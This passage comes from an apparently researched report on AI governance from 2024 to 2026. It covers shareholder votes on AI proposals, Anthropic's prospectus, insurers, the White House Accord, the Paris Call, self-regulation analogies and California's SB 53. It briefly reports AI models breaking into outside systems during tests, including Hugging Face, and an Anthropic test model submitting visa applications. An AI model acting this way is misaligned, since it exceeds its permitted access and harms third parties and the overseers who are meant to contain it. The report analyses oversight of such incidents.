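| Alphabet, 2026 | An outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Meta, 2026 | A report on oversight of data used in AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
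| Meta, 2026 | A data protection assessment of its chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |

A pension trust of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, filed the 2024 Apple proposal, according to Sustainable Investor. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed the one at Apple a year later. It lost by almost 8 billion votes to 1 billion, Mobile World Live reported. The group's proposals at Alphabet and Meta covered risks to "public welfare" as well as to the companies' finances. Microsoft (2025) and Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) give the official vote counts for Microsoft and Meta. Microsoft's shareholders also rejected three proposals on AI risk in 2024, when the board pointed to its existing safeguards, according to GeekWire.

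Shareholders did not use any of the proposals in the table to ask whether a company had followed its safety framework or kept its Seoul commitments. The closest proposal was the request for an outside assessment of misinformation. British legislators asked why Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and Alphabet's shareholders could have asked the same question.

Support has also fallen. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) puts average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at 21.4% in 2024, 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Glass Lewis, a shareholder voting adviser, thinks investors are reluctant to override a board unless there is a clear problem and a sensible remedy. The 2026 fall partly reflects a different mix of proposals. Support for the data proposal hardly changed at Alphabet or Meta, while a new proposal for a worker-oriented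 AI council at Amazon got 0.001%.

### How the large funds voted

Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, publishes its votes and its reasons for many of them. It backed the 2024 Apple proposal, as did the British asset managers Legal & General and abrdn. iMore's *Apple may be forced to reveal its AI plans to shareholders* reports that Legal & General had already met Apple about the subject but had not received the commitment it wanted.

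At Alphabet in 2026, NBIM voted for the misinformation assessment and for a report on customer data privacy, because it wanted better disclosure. It voted against the data proposal and the change to the audit committee's charter, because it saw no significant gaps in how Alphabet managed or reported those risks. NBIM made the same distinction at Meta, where it supported the chatbot assessment but not the data report. At Microsoft, NBIM opposed both proposals in the table. It also voted against re-electing Satya Nadella to the board, but only because he is both chair and chief executive.

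These reasons are standard paragraphs, and NBIM used the same one for both misinformation and privacy. Alphabet's managers could not learn from it which facts the fund thought were missing, unless NBIM told them privately.

The largest index-fund managers rarely back proposals of this kind. In 2024 BlackRock supported about 4% of the environmental and social proposals it voted on, and Vanguard supported none in the United States. Both considered many of them too prescriptive or unnecessary.

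### When founders hold the votes

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class C shares carry none, and its Class B shares, almost all held by insiders, carry ten. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control 52.7% of the votes, so no shareholder proposal can pass if both oppose it.

The misinformation proposal shows how much this affects the headline figure. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) provides the numbers:

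- Shareholders cast 12,370 million votes, including abstentions, and 1,146 million were in favour. That is 9.3%.
- The 836 million Class B shares carried 8,358 million votes. Alphabet does not publish results by class, so the calculation assumes that all of these went against the proposal.
- Removing them leaves 4,013 million votes. The same 1,146 million in favour are now 28.6%.

This is the maximum possible support among Class A holders, given the vote count. The true figure is lower if any Class B holders voted in favour or did not vote.

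Founder control therefore hid much outside support for the AI proposals, but it did not cause their defeat, because most outside votes were also against them. By contrast, a proposal to give every share one vote got 31.1% officially and an estimated 95.9% without the Class B shares. *Meta AGM Results*, which removes Mark Zuckerberg's votes from Meta's totals, likewise finds majorities for equal voting but not for either AI proposal.

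Outside shareholders have backed at least one proposal about the misuse of technology. A member of a religious order that filed a proposal at Palantir said 56% of the company's non-insider investors voted for a human rights impact assessment. The quotation comes from Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a campaign document for a similar vote at Microsoft.

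Outside investors have even less power in newer listings. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June 2026 with Elon Musk holding 82.4% of the votes, according to Universal Asset Owners (2026).

### What private talks have obtained

Stewardship includes private meetings as well as votes. NBIM's *Responsible investment 2025* reports 3,198 meetings with companies that year, on all subjects. In its published expectations on AI, NBIM says companies should have their AI systems and risk management independently verified and regularly audited, neither of which the Seoul commitments require.

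NBIM is a minority shareholder and says it does not dictate operational decisions. It answers public consultations and meets regulators, but it does not engage with members of parliament or foreign governments, so it will not lobby legislators to require an audit if a developer refuses one.

Other funds differ on which harms they consider. The public pension funds of San Francisco and Vermont may vote against directors if poor AI oversight has materially harmed shareholders. The British pension manager Railpen also considers harms to society, such as misinformation and job losses. This difference matters for safety pledges because a model could hurt many people without reducing its developer's profits.

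Investors also act together. The World Benchmarking Alliance coordinates a coalition that asks technology companies to publish ethical principles for AI, a modest request because most large developers already have some. A group with stronger demands refiled the Microsoft human rights proposal for the meeting on 8 December 2026. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice, the group's members held more than $300 million in shares, up from $80 million a year earlier, though that is still a tiny fraction of the company.

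Alphabet investors with less than 1% of the shares asked to meet management after the board opposed a report on data risks. Fortune (2026) reported that the investors did not expect to win the vote but hoped the pressure would lead to a review. The privacy proposal got 6% of the vote.

Concrete results are scarce. Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and later cited it as a reason to reject a proposal that the audit committee oversee AI. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats this proposal as the only one that could be said to have influenced the company. But the new committee met only once in 2025, and Alphabet may have wanted it anyway.

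Shareholders are also losing some of their access to the ballot. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, used to review companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals, but stopped for the 2026 season. Amazon tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025, four of which still reached a vote. It tried to exclude seven in 2026, and Glass Lewis found that none of them reached a vote. Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027, even as the SEC moves to end federal oversight of such votes (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

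### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus in June 2026 and published the full text in October. A prospectus describes a company's business, finances and risks to potential buyers before a public share sale.

The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In it, Anthropic warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

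Reporters found these warnings extreme, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played down the danger. He noted that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats keeping models under control mostly as an ordinary business issue. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that the filing contains little about risks to people other than investors, and called for a second prospectus to cover them. The current form does not require one because it is meant to protect buyers of shares.

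Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. This fits Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause. He also thinks the filing understates how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

Public shareholders will probably have little say over these choices. According to Mowshowitz, the founders keep control through a special class of shares and, together with employees, can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. Founder control could also protect safety spending from shareholders who want higher profits, but only if the founders support that spending.

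### How a prospectus can make a promise enforceable

The Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, misstates or omits a material fact, meaning one important to a reasonable investor. Buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable unless they made a reasonable investigation.

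Suppose Norvale, the invented developer, writes in its prospectus, "An outside evaluator tests every model before release," but it released one untested model in March. When this becomes known, the share price falls. Investors who bought shares could recover their losses even if the error was an honest mistake, provided a court found it material. If the sentence had appeared only on Norvale's website, investors suing for securities fraud would generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

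Norvale would be safer saying "We intend to test every model", but the US law that protects many forecasts from private lawsuits does not cover initial public offerings. Norvale would have to rely on other defences, such as clear warnings about what might prevent the tests.

Warning investors about a risk may not protect a company if the problem has already occurred. Alphabet told investors that privacy failures could hurt its business, but did not tell them that it had already found a flaw exposing users' data on its Google+ network. A federal appeals court revived a lawsuit over this in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. By the same logic, a developer whose models have already broken into outside systems should not describe such break-ins as only a possibility.

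The law covers the version of the filing in force when the SEC allows the sale, so Anthropic could still revise its October text. Any compensation would go to shareholders, not to people harmed by a model. Fear of lawsuits may also help explain why the filing seemed both alarming and cautious.

Investors have so far found it easier to sue over money than over safety. A 2026 lawsuit accuses Microsoft of misleading shareholders about the success of its Copilot assistant and its partnership with OpenAI (Okemwa, 2026, *Shareholders say Microsoft’s AI story doesn’t match reality as Azure's growth plateaus*).

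### OpenAI delays its own offering

In September 2026 Sam Altman said OpenAI would not go public that year, calling it an "ill-advised moment" for an offering. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he cited the work needed on safety and alignment (making models act as people intend), and on cooperation between industry and governments. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) notes that market conditions were not the reason.

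The explanation is plausible, because OpenAI was still dealing with the Hugging Face break-in and a newly listed company faces pressure to report growth every quarter. But waiting also let OpenAI avoid describing the break-in to investors under strict liability while senators were investigating it. The delay did not hold up GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released nine days before Altman's remarks became public.

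### Lenders and insurers

A lender can write a safety promise into a loan as a covenant, a condition the borrower must keep. If a developer released a model without running an agreed test, the lender could raise the interest rate or demand early repayment. Loan agreements are often private, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether one contains such a term. Because lenders care mainly about repayment, they may prefer covenants on debt and cash.

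Insurers have more reason than investors to care about accidents. They can require particular safeguards in their policies, as many cyber insurers did when they began asking customers to use more than a password to log in. An insurer could require outside tests before it covers an AI developer or a company that uses the developer's models.

Many insurers have started by limiting what they cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for claims arising from almost any use of AI. Insurers usually count on most customers not having an accident in the same year, and they worry that one flaw in a popular model could cause thousands of claims at once.

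Exclusions leave more of the loss with developers and their customers, which gives both a reason to be careful. But an insurer that doesn't cover these losses has no reason to inspect the companies. The potential losses are also large compared with what ordinary policies cover. For example, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case brought by authors.

Some insurers price the risk instead. Armilla, a Canadian company, worked with underwriters at Lloyd's of London on a policy that pays when an AI system performs worse than expected. The start-up AIUC combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. AIUC's approach comes closer to enforcing a pledge, because a company that fails the audit may pay more or lose its cover. These products mostly cover failures by chatbots and agents in ordinary business, which insurers can test repeatedly, but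 insurers have no comparable record for estimating the cost of an engineered epidemic.

### Which motive has prevailed

Investors who could restrain AI developers also profit when those companies grow. NBIM owns 1.28% of the chipmaker Nvidia. It says it is "all-in" on AI in its own work, according to European Pensions' *NBIM ‘all-in on AI’ as it publishes updated strategy*, and it uses Anthropic's Claude to screen more than 7,000 companies for problems such as forced labour, as TradeArabia reported. According to IPE, its chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, said the fund could not simply sell its shares in AI companies, even though its stress test showed a more severe AI downturn than the previous year's test had.

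A fund that holds shares in most of the market also has a reason to want safety, because it owns shares in the banks, hospitals and power companies that one developer's model could damage. *Universal Asset Owners* argues that such a fund cannot escape the harm by selling its shares in the developer, so it has to use its influence.

So far the desire for growth has been stronger. Microsoft's shareholders re-elected Nadella with 93% of the vote in 2025. Alphabet's re-elected Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, with almost 99% in 2026, after the company had increased its capital spending by 74% in a year, to $91.4 billion. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and taken on roughly $800 billion in computing commitments. Those commitments equal about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Its revenue is growing fast, but the commitments would make a long pause expensive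 for both the company and its investors.

OpenAI's investors have also favoured continuity in its leadership. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, major investors and most of the staff pushed for his return, and he was back within five days. The board had accused him of a lack of candour and cited no specific safety dispute, so the episode was not simply a choice between safety and profit.

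Some proposals were badly designed, and funds may press harder in private, so low votes do not prove that investors are indifferent. But any such pressure did not stop Google DeepMind and Meta from weakening their commitments to pause during these years, and none of the AI proposals put to their shareholders in 2026 asked them to restore those commitments.

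## September to November 2026: The White House Accord, the Paris Call and plans for an industry standards body

The Trump administration obtained new safety promises from AI developers, though shareholders had not asked the companies to restore their earlier ones. On 29 September 2026 the President and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to control the risks of their models and to let others check those controls. A different group of companies signed the Paris Call in November. By then, three developers had begun discussing a permanent body to test models before release.

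### How the accord came about

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. In early September an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning of AI's threat to humanity. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that within days Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk all said AI development needed to slow down. The companies' proposals depended on cooperation between rivals and, to some extent, on regulation. Trump resisted, partly because the White House did not want to lose the US lead over China.

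The White House Accord, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. It did not slow AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord's better-known name comes from an executive order that Trump signed the same day. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the order replaces the term "artificial intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" in the accord therefore means AI in general, not only systems more capable than people.

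Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company, and Altman spoke at its developer conference that day. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, stood with the signatories at the White House. SpaceX owns xAI, so later government statements list SpaceX as the signatory.

### The four layers

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out nearly the whole text. Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits", which closely follow the way listed companies check their own accounts:

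| Layer | What the company promises | Equivalent in financial reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they act as intended, during training and deployment | Managers' controls over payments and bookkeeping |
| 2 | An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Internal audit |
| 3 | An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | External audit |
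| 4 | An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure problems are fixed | The board's audit committee |

The internal controls have to cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. They also have to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This requirement is the most specific in the accord and clearly responds to the summer's incidents. But the companies promised robust controls and did not promise to prevent every break-in, so after another incident a company could say that its controls were robust and had failed anyway.

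The internal team must find problems and make sure they are fixed. The accord doesn't specify how senior the team must be, or whether it can overrule the people who want to launch a model. At a bank, internal auditors usually report to the board's audit committee so that the managers they criticise cannot easily silence them. The accord's board committee could offer the same protection, since it hears from the internal auditors directly.

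External audit is the biggest advance on earlier pledges, since the Seoul commitments only required companies to explain what part outsiders played, if any. Auditing controls also differs from testing a model. A tester might find that a model can break into a network, while an auditor would check whether the company's alarms went off, who responded and how quickly.

The board committee may be weaker than it sounds, because the founders who control the votes at Alphabet and SpaceX can replace directors who challenge them, and the accord does not define "independent".

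The companies also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards and update them as models improve. In a final clause, they accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and say they will take the steps whether or not the law requires it. Unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord has no expiry clause.

The accord does not set capability thresholds or oblige a company to delay a model that fails an assessment. The Seoul commitments at least included a promise to stop in extreme cases. The accord says its four layers will give the public confidence, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the auditors' findings or explain how else the public would learn of them.

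### What financial audits have that the accord lacks

Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, formally had all four layers: internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors. But the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also worked on Enron's internal audits, and in 2000 it earned about $25 million for auditing the company and $27 million for other services. Andersen therefore had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron.

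Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the American system now has several features that the accord lacks:

- **Set standards.** Accounting rules define what a company must report, and auditing rules define how an auditor must check it.
- *Licensed auditors.* States license individual accountants. A national board registers the firms that audit listed companies, inspects their work and can bar them.
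- *Independence rules.* An auditor may not design the financial systems it audits, and the partner in charge must hand over to someone else after five years.
- *Published opinions.* The auditor's opinion appears in the annual report, so investors can see when it is bad.
- *Penalties.* Executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes a similar comparison. The accord does not define who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI audits, and would gain from stricter requirements, but the gaps are easy to confirm by reading the accord.

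Suppose Norvale, the invented developer, hires the consultancy that designed its monitoring software, and they agree that the review will cover hacking but not biological weapons. The consultancy finds that the alarms work and reports this to a committee of three directors. Norvale then announces that an independent auditor has assessed its controls. A critic could object that the consultancy reviewed software it had designed, but the accord doesn't define "independent". Because the report is unpublished, the critic may also never learn that it left out biological weapons.

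Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose any business ties with the developer, and state in their reports what they did not examine. Some of this already exists for ordinary AI products. The American accountants' institute and AIUC, a start-up that combines insurance with audits, have announced a joint service that pairs a standard examination of a company's security controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

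The comparison with accounting has limits. An auditor can check whether a company's cash balance matches its bank statement, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model will behave well in untested situations. Standards for auditing AI controls would have to leave room for methods that don't exist yet, but they should still include rules on conflicts of interest, which require no new science.

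### How people reacted

Trump compared the accord to "a constitution", called it morally binding and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he also argued that outsiders would struggle to inspect such complex models. That is a fair warning about a badly staffed inspectorate, but it is in tension with the accord's own reliance on outsiders to assess the companies' controls. Britain's AI Security Institute also already tests leading models.

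When asked who would deal with misuse, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noted that he left out the FTC, the agency with the clearest power to act against a company that misleads consumers about its promises.

David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the President's leadership. Amodei signed but told reporters the accord was only "a start". Mark Zuckerberg used the same words, though the two may have meant different things, since Amodei had been the most prominent advocate of slowing down. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* describes how founders and venture capitalists in San Francisco were delighted that the White House did not want to regulate them.

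The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave the accord qualified approval. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Critics wanted the companies to face legal consequences. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that the only way to reduce the harms was through "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics". The accord gives people harmed by a model no new right to compensation, and a company that spends less on safety still gains time on its rivals. Pascal overstates this, because a good audit could also prevent some harms, but an audit that a company can ignore does little to change the race dynamics.

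The best argument for the accord is that it was quick. Congress was deadlocked and Trump opposed new legislation, so the alternative that September was probably no federal agreement.

### What the signatories had done by December

The government followed up through a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. It also asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risk (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

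Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on the accord. Another member, Emil Michael, was to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders said that late notification and inadequate fixes would "not be tolerated". But they discussed no new laws or rules at the October meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

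The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the companies and agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety, take on an outside auditor, and announce a dated roadmap for technical controls |
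| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for the controls, and try to convene independent directors to check compliance |

These dates make the accord much easier to check, but their order is odd. Each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs to have standards for the auditor to apply. The board committees are meant to review compliance by the end of January, but there is no deadline for finishing an audit, so they may have no findings to read. Companies have to announce only the roadmap, so a company could hire an auditor on time without naming the auditor.

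LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but says nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. The accord itself remains voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding". Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the White House said only that companies "will aim" to meet the commitments.

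Neither LaCasse nor Faisal names an auditor, an internal team or a board committee at any of the six companies. Some companies have earlier arrangements they could build on. OpenAI has its embedded assessors and its Safety and Security Committee, Anthropic has rules for choosing outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, and Alphabet has its Risk and Compliance Committee. Meta, Nvidia and xAI do not appear to have announced an auditor or a board committee for the accord.

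It is too early to call any of this a breach, because the first deadline has not passed. The meeting on 3 December is the clearest sign that the companies and the government are still working on the accord, but the companies do not appear to have published any shared standards.

According to Faisal, the task force and the companies will now communicate through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association. Nvidia and xAI were not members at the end of 2024, so unless they have joined since, they will be taking part through an association they don't belong to. A single channel could help the companies write common standards, but it could also make it harder for outsiders to see which company is causing delays.

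### The Paris Call

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

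The signatories of the Paris Call promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The words "where appropriate" greatly weaken the promise on testing, because a company can decide that a particular model doesn't need it. The Call is looser on testing than the White House Accord, which requires every company to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator.

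The promise to share alerts could be more useful. If one developer finds that its models can escape a common type of test environment, other developers may be running the same software. A warning could prevent a second break-in if it arrives within a day, but not if it arrives after three months. The Paris Call sets no time limit for alerts, so a company could wait three months and still keep its word.

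OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the White House Accord and the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed only the Accord, and Microsoft signed only the Call. Companies can therefore choose the pledges that suit them, and anyone who wants to know what a developer has promised has to check several lists.

In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that also signed the Dumfries House Principles, a set of ten that came out of a meeting King Charles had hosted in Scotland two months earlier. Developers agreed to build AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. The Ditchley Foundation, which runs conferences on British-American relations, drafted the text. LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They are broader than either the accord or the Paris Call. They include values such as prudence and respect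 for human dignity, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a company had failed to uphold them.

### Demis Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body to test advanced models. He wanted the testing to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that, by mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test models before deployment. The talks had started before that month's calls for a slowdown.

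Amodei proposed giving outside evaluators "employee-like access" to AI companies so they could verify whether the companies were keeping their safety commitments. Musk suggested that rival companies, including "three or four of the leading Chinese companies", test each other's models before release. Rivals have a strong motive to find flaws, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them and to learn how the models work.

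A shared body would solve some of the accord's problems. A company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one, but a single body could apply the same tests to every company. It could also pay specialists more than a government agency can, and change its tests faster than Congress can change a law.

But testing alone doesn't give anyone the power to stop a dangerous release. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She listed measurement standards, ways to report failed checks to the right people, a duty to fix the problems, and clear responsibilities. Other industries have tried regulating themselves both with and without such tools.

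### Stockbrokers: a private body backed by law

FINRA is an industry body, but American law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join it. It sets exams for brokers and can bar them from the profession. It also inspects firms and can fine or expel them. The SEC approves most of FINRA's rules, inspects it and hears appeals against its penalties.

An industry can capture its own regulator even when the regulator has these powers. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had failed to act against dealers on the Nasdaq market who kept trading costs artificially high. Dealers had too much influence over the association meant to discipline them. The SEC made the association reorganise and spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. Without a government agency above it, the association would have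 had much less reason to change.

A body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI set up by agreement would have FINRA's structure but not its powers. A developer that disliked the results could leave, and one that never joined could keep selling its models. To give the body FINRA's powers, Congress would have to make membership compulsory and assign an agency to supervise it.

### Nuclear power: inspections without a legal duty

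The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shows that an industry body can work with somewhat less law. American utilities founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, because they realised that another accident anywhere could shut down all their plants. Joseph Rees's 1994 book about the institute is called *Hostages of Each Other*.

INPO sends teams of its own staff and engineers from other plants to inspect each plant for a couple of weeks, usually about every two years. They watch operators at work, interview staff and rate the plant. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but tells the chief executives of the other utilities, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose businesses the plant endangers. The industry's insurer also considers the ratings when setting premiums.

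INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did little until 1987, when the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission found operators asleep in the control room and ordered a shutdown. INPO then wrote to the owner's board about its managers' failures, and the company's top executives left. Rees treats the commission as the "gorilla in the closet", whose power makes companies take INPO's private criticism seriously.

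Emergency shutdowns became much rarer at American nuclear plants during the 1980s. INPO probably contributed, but the commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the two effects are hard to separate.

AI developers share the utilities' problem to some extent. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, legislators questioned Anthropic too. But most utilities in the 1980s had regional monopolies and could share what they knew without losing customers to each other. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and an inspector from a rival could learn secrets worth billions. Using inspectors who work only for the standards body would reduce this risk.

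### Chemicals: a code without sanctions

The American chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's main trade association had to accept the programme's codes on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and transport. In its first years, companies assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. The association could expel a company that didn't comply, but it was not known to have expelled any.

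King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on toxic chemical releases, which American factories have to report to the government. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business, because a large pesticide plant will release more than a small paint factory even if it is better run.

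The study found that companies with worse pollution for their type of business were more likely to be members, and that members then improved more slowly than non-members. These results don't support the idea that signing the code made companies clean up faster. They also don't prove that joining made a company worse, since members may have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't capture.

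King and Lenox argue that a code without sanctions attracts free riders. A company with a bad reputation gains the most from displaying the programme's logo, and if nobody checks, it can keep the logo without paying for cleaner equipment. Careless members then benefit from the good name of careful ones, who have less reason to stay careful.

The programme may have done better on accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that it reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by nearly 70%, after accounting for differences in which companies joined. One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's plant and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If this is right, voluntary AI pledges should work better against failures that hurt the developer, such as the theft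 of its model weights, than against harms to strangers, such as a chatbot helping someone make a biological weapon.

### What made the difference

| | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company stay out? | No, if it trades for the public | In theory, but every nuclear utility joined | Yes, by leaving the trade association | Yes |
| Who checks? | FINRA's own examiners | INPO staff and engineers from other plants | The company itself | An auditor the company hires |
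| What happens to a company that fails? | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Peer pressure and higher premiums | Expulsion, in theory | Nothing stated |
| Which agency stands behind it? | SEC | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None that enforced the code | A task force with no stated power to penalise |

In the two stronger systems, inspectors are not chosen by the company, and a regulator can close a business. INPO does not need fines because a bad rating costs a utility money and embarrasses its chief executive in front of peers. INPO keeps its ratings secret, so publicity does not explain why two systems succeeded and the other failed. But that secrecy works because the regulator can inspect the plants itself, and no American agency has a comparable role with AI models.

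The White House Accord is stronger than Responsible Care was in the 1990s, because it requires an outside auditor, but it is much closer to that programme than to INPO. The companies could narrow the gap without waiting for Congress. They could let a shared body choose each company's auditor, and agree to delay any model that fails until the auditor confirms the problem is fixed. They could also set up a joint insurer, as the nuclear utilities did, and charge higher premiums to members with weak controls. Competition law might complicate an agreement between rivals to hold back products, so they would need government advice on how to write it.

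## 2025 to December 2026: pledges written into law, and the first attempts at enforcement

In the White House Accord, six companies accepted that it might make sense to turn their promises into law over time. California had done this a year earlier with one earlier pledge, which companies made at Seoul, to publish safety frameworks. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and lets the state seek penalties if they don't follow it.

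### How SB 53 binds a company to its own policy

California's legislature first passed a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Senator Scott Wiener returned the next year with SB 53, which a committee of the California State Assembly described as "very light-touch". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted the same shift from liability towards transparency in bills from New York and Michigan.

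In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature cited the failings of voluntary reporting as a reason for the law. It found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public.

The law covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, so a start-up with a dangerous model but less revenue is exempt from them.

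A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company. The law doesn't specify where a threshold should be or which safeguards are good enough.

The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. It doesn't need anyone's approval, so it can weaken the framework as long as it explains why.

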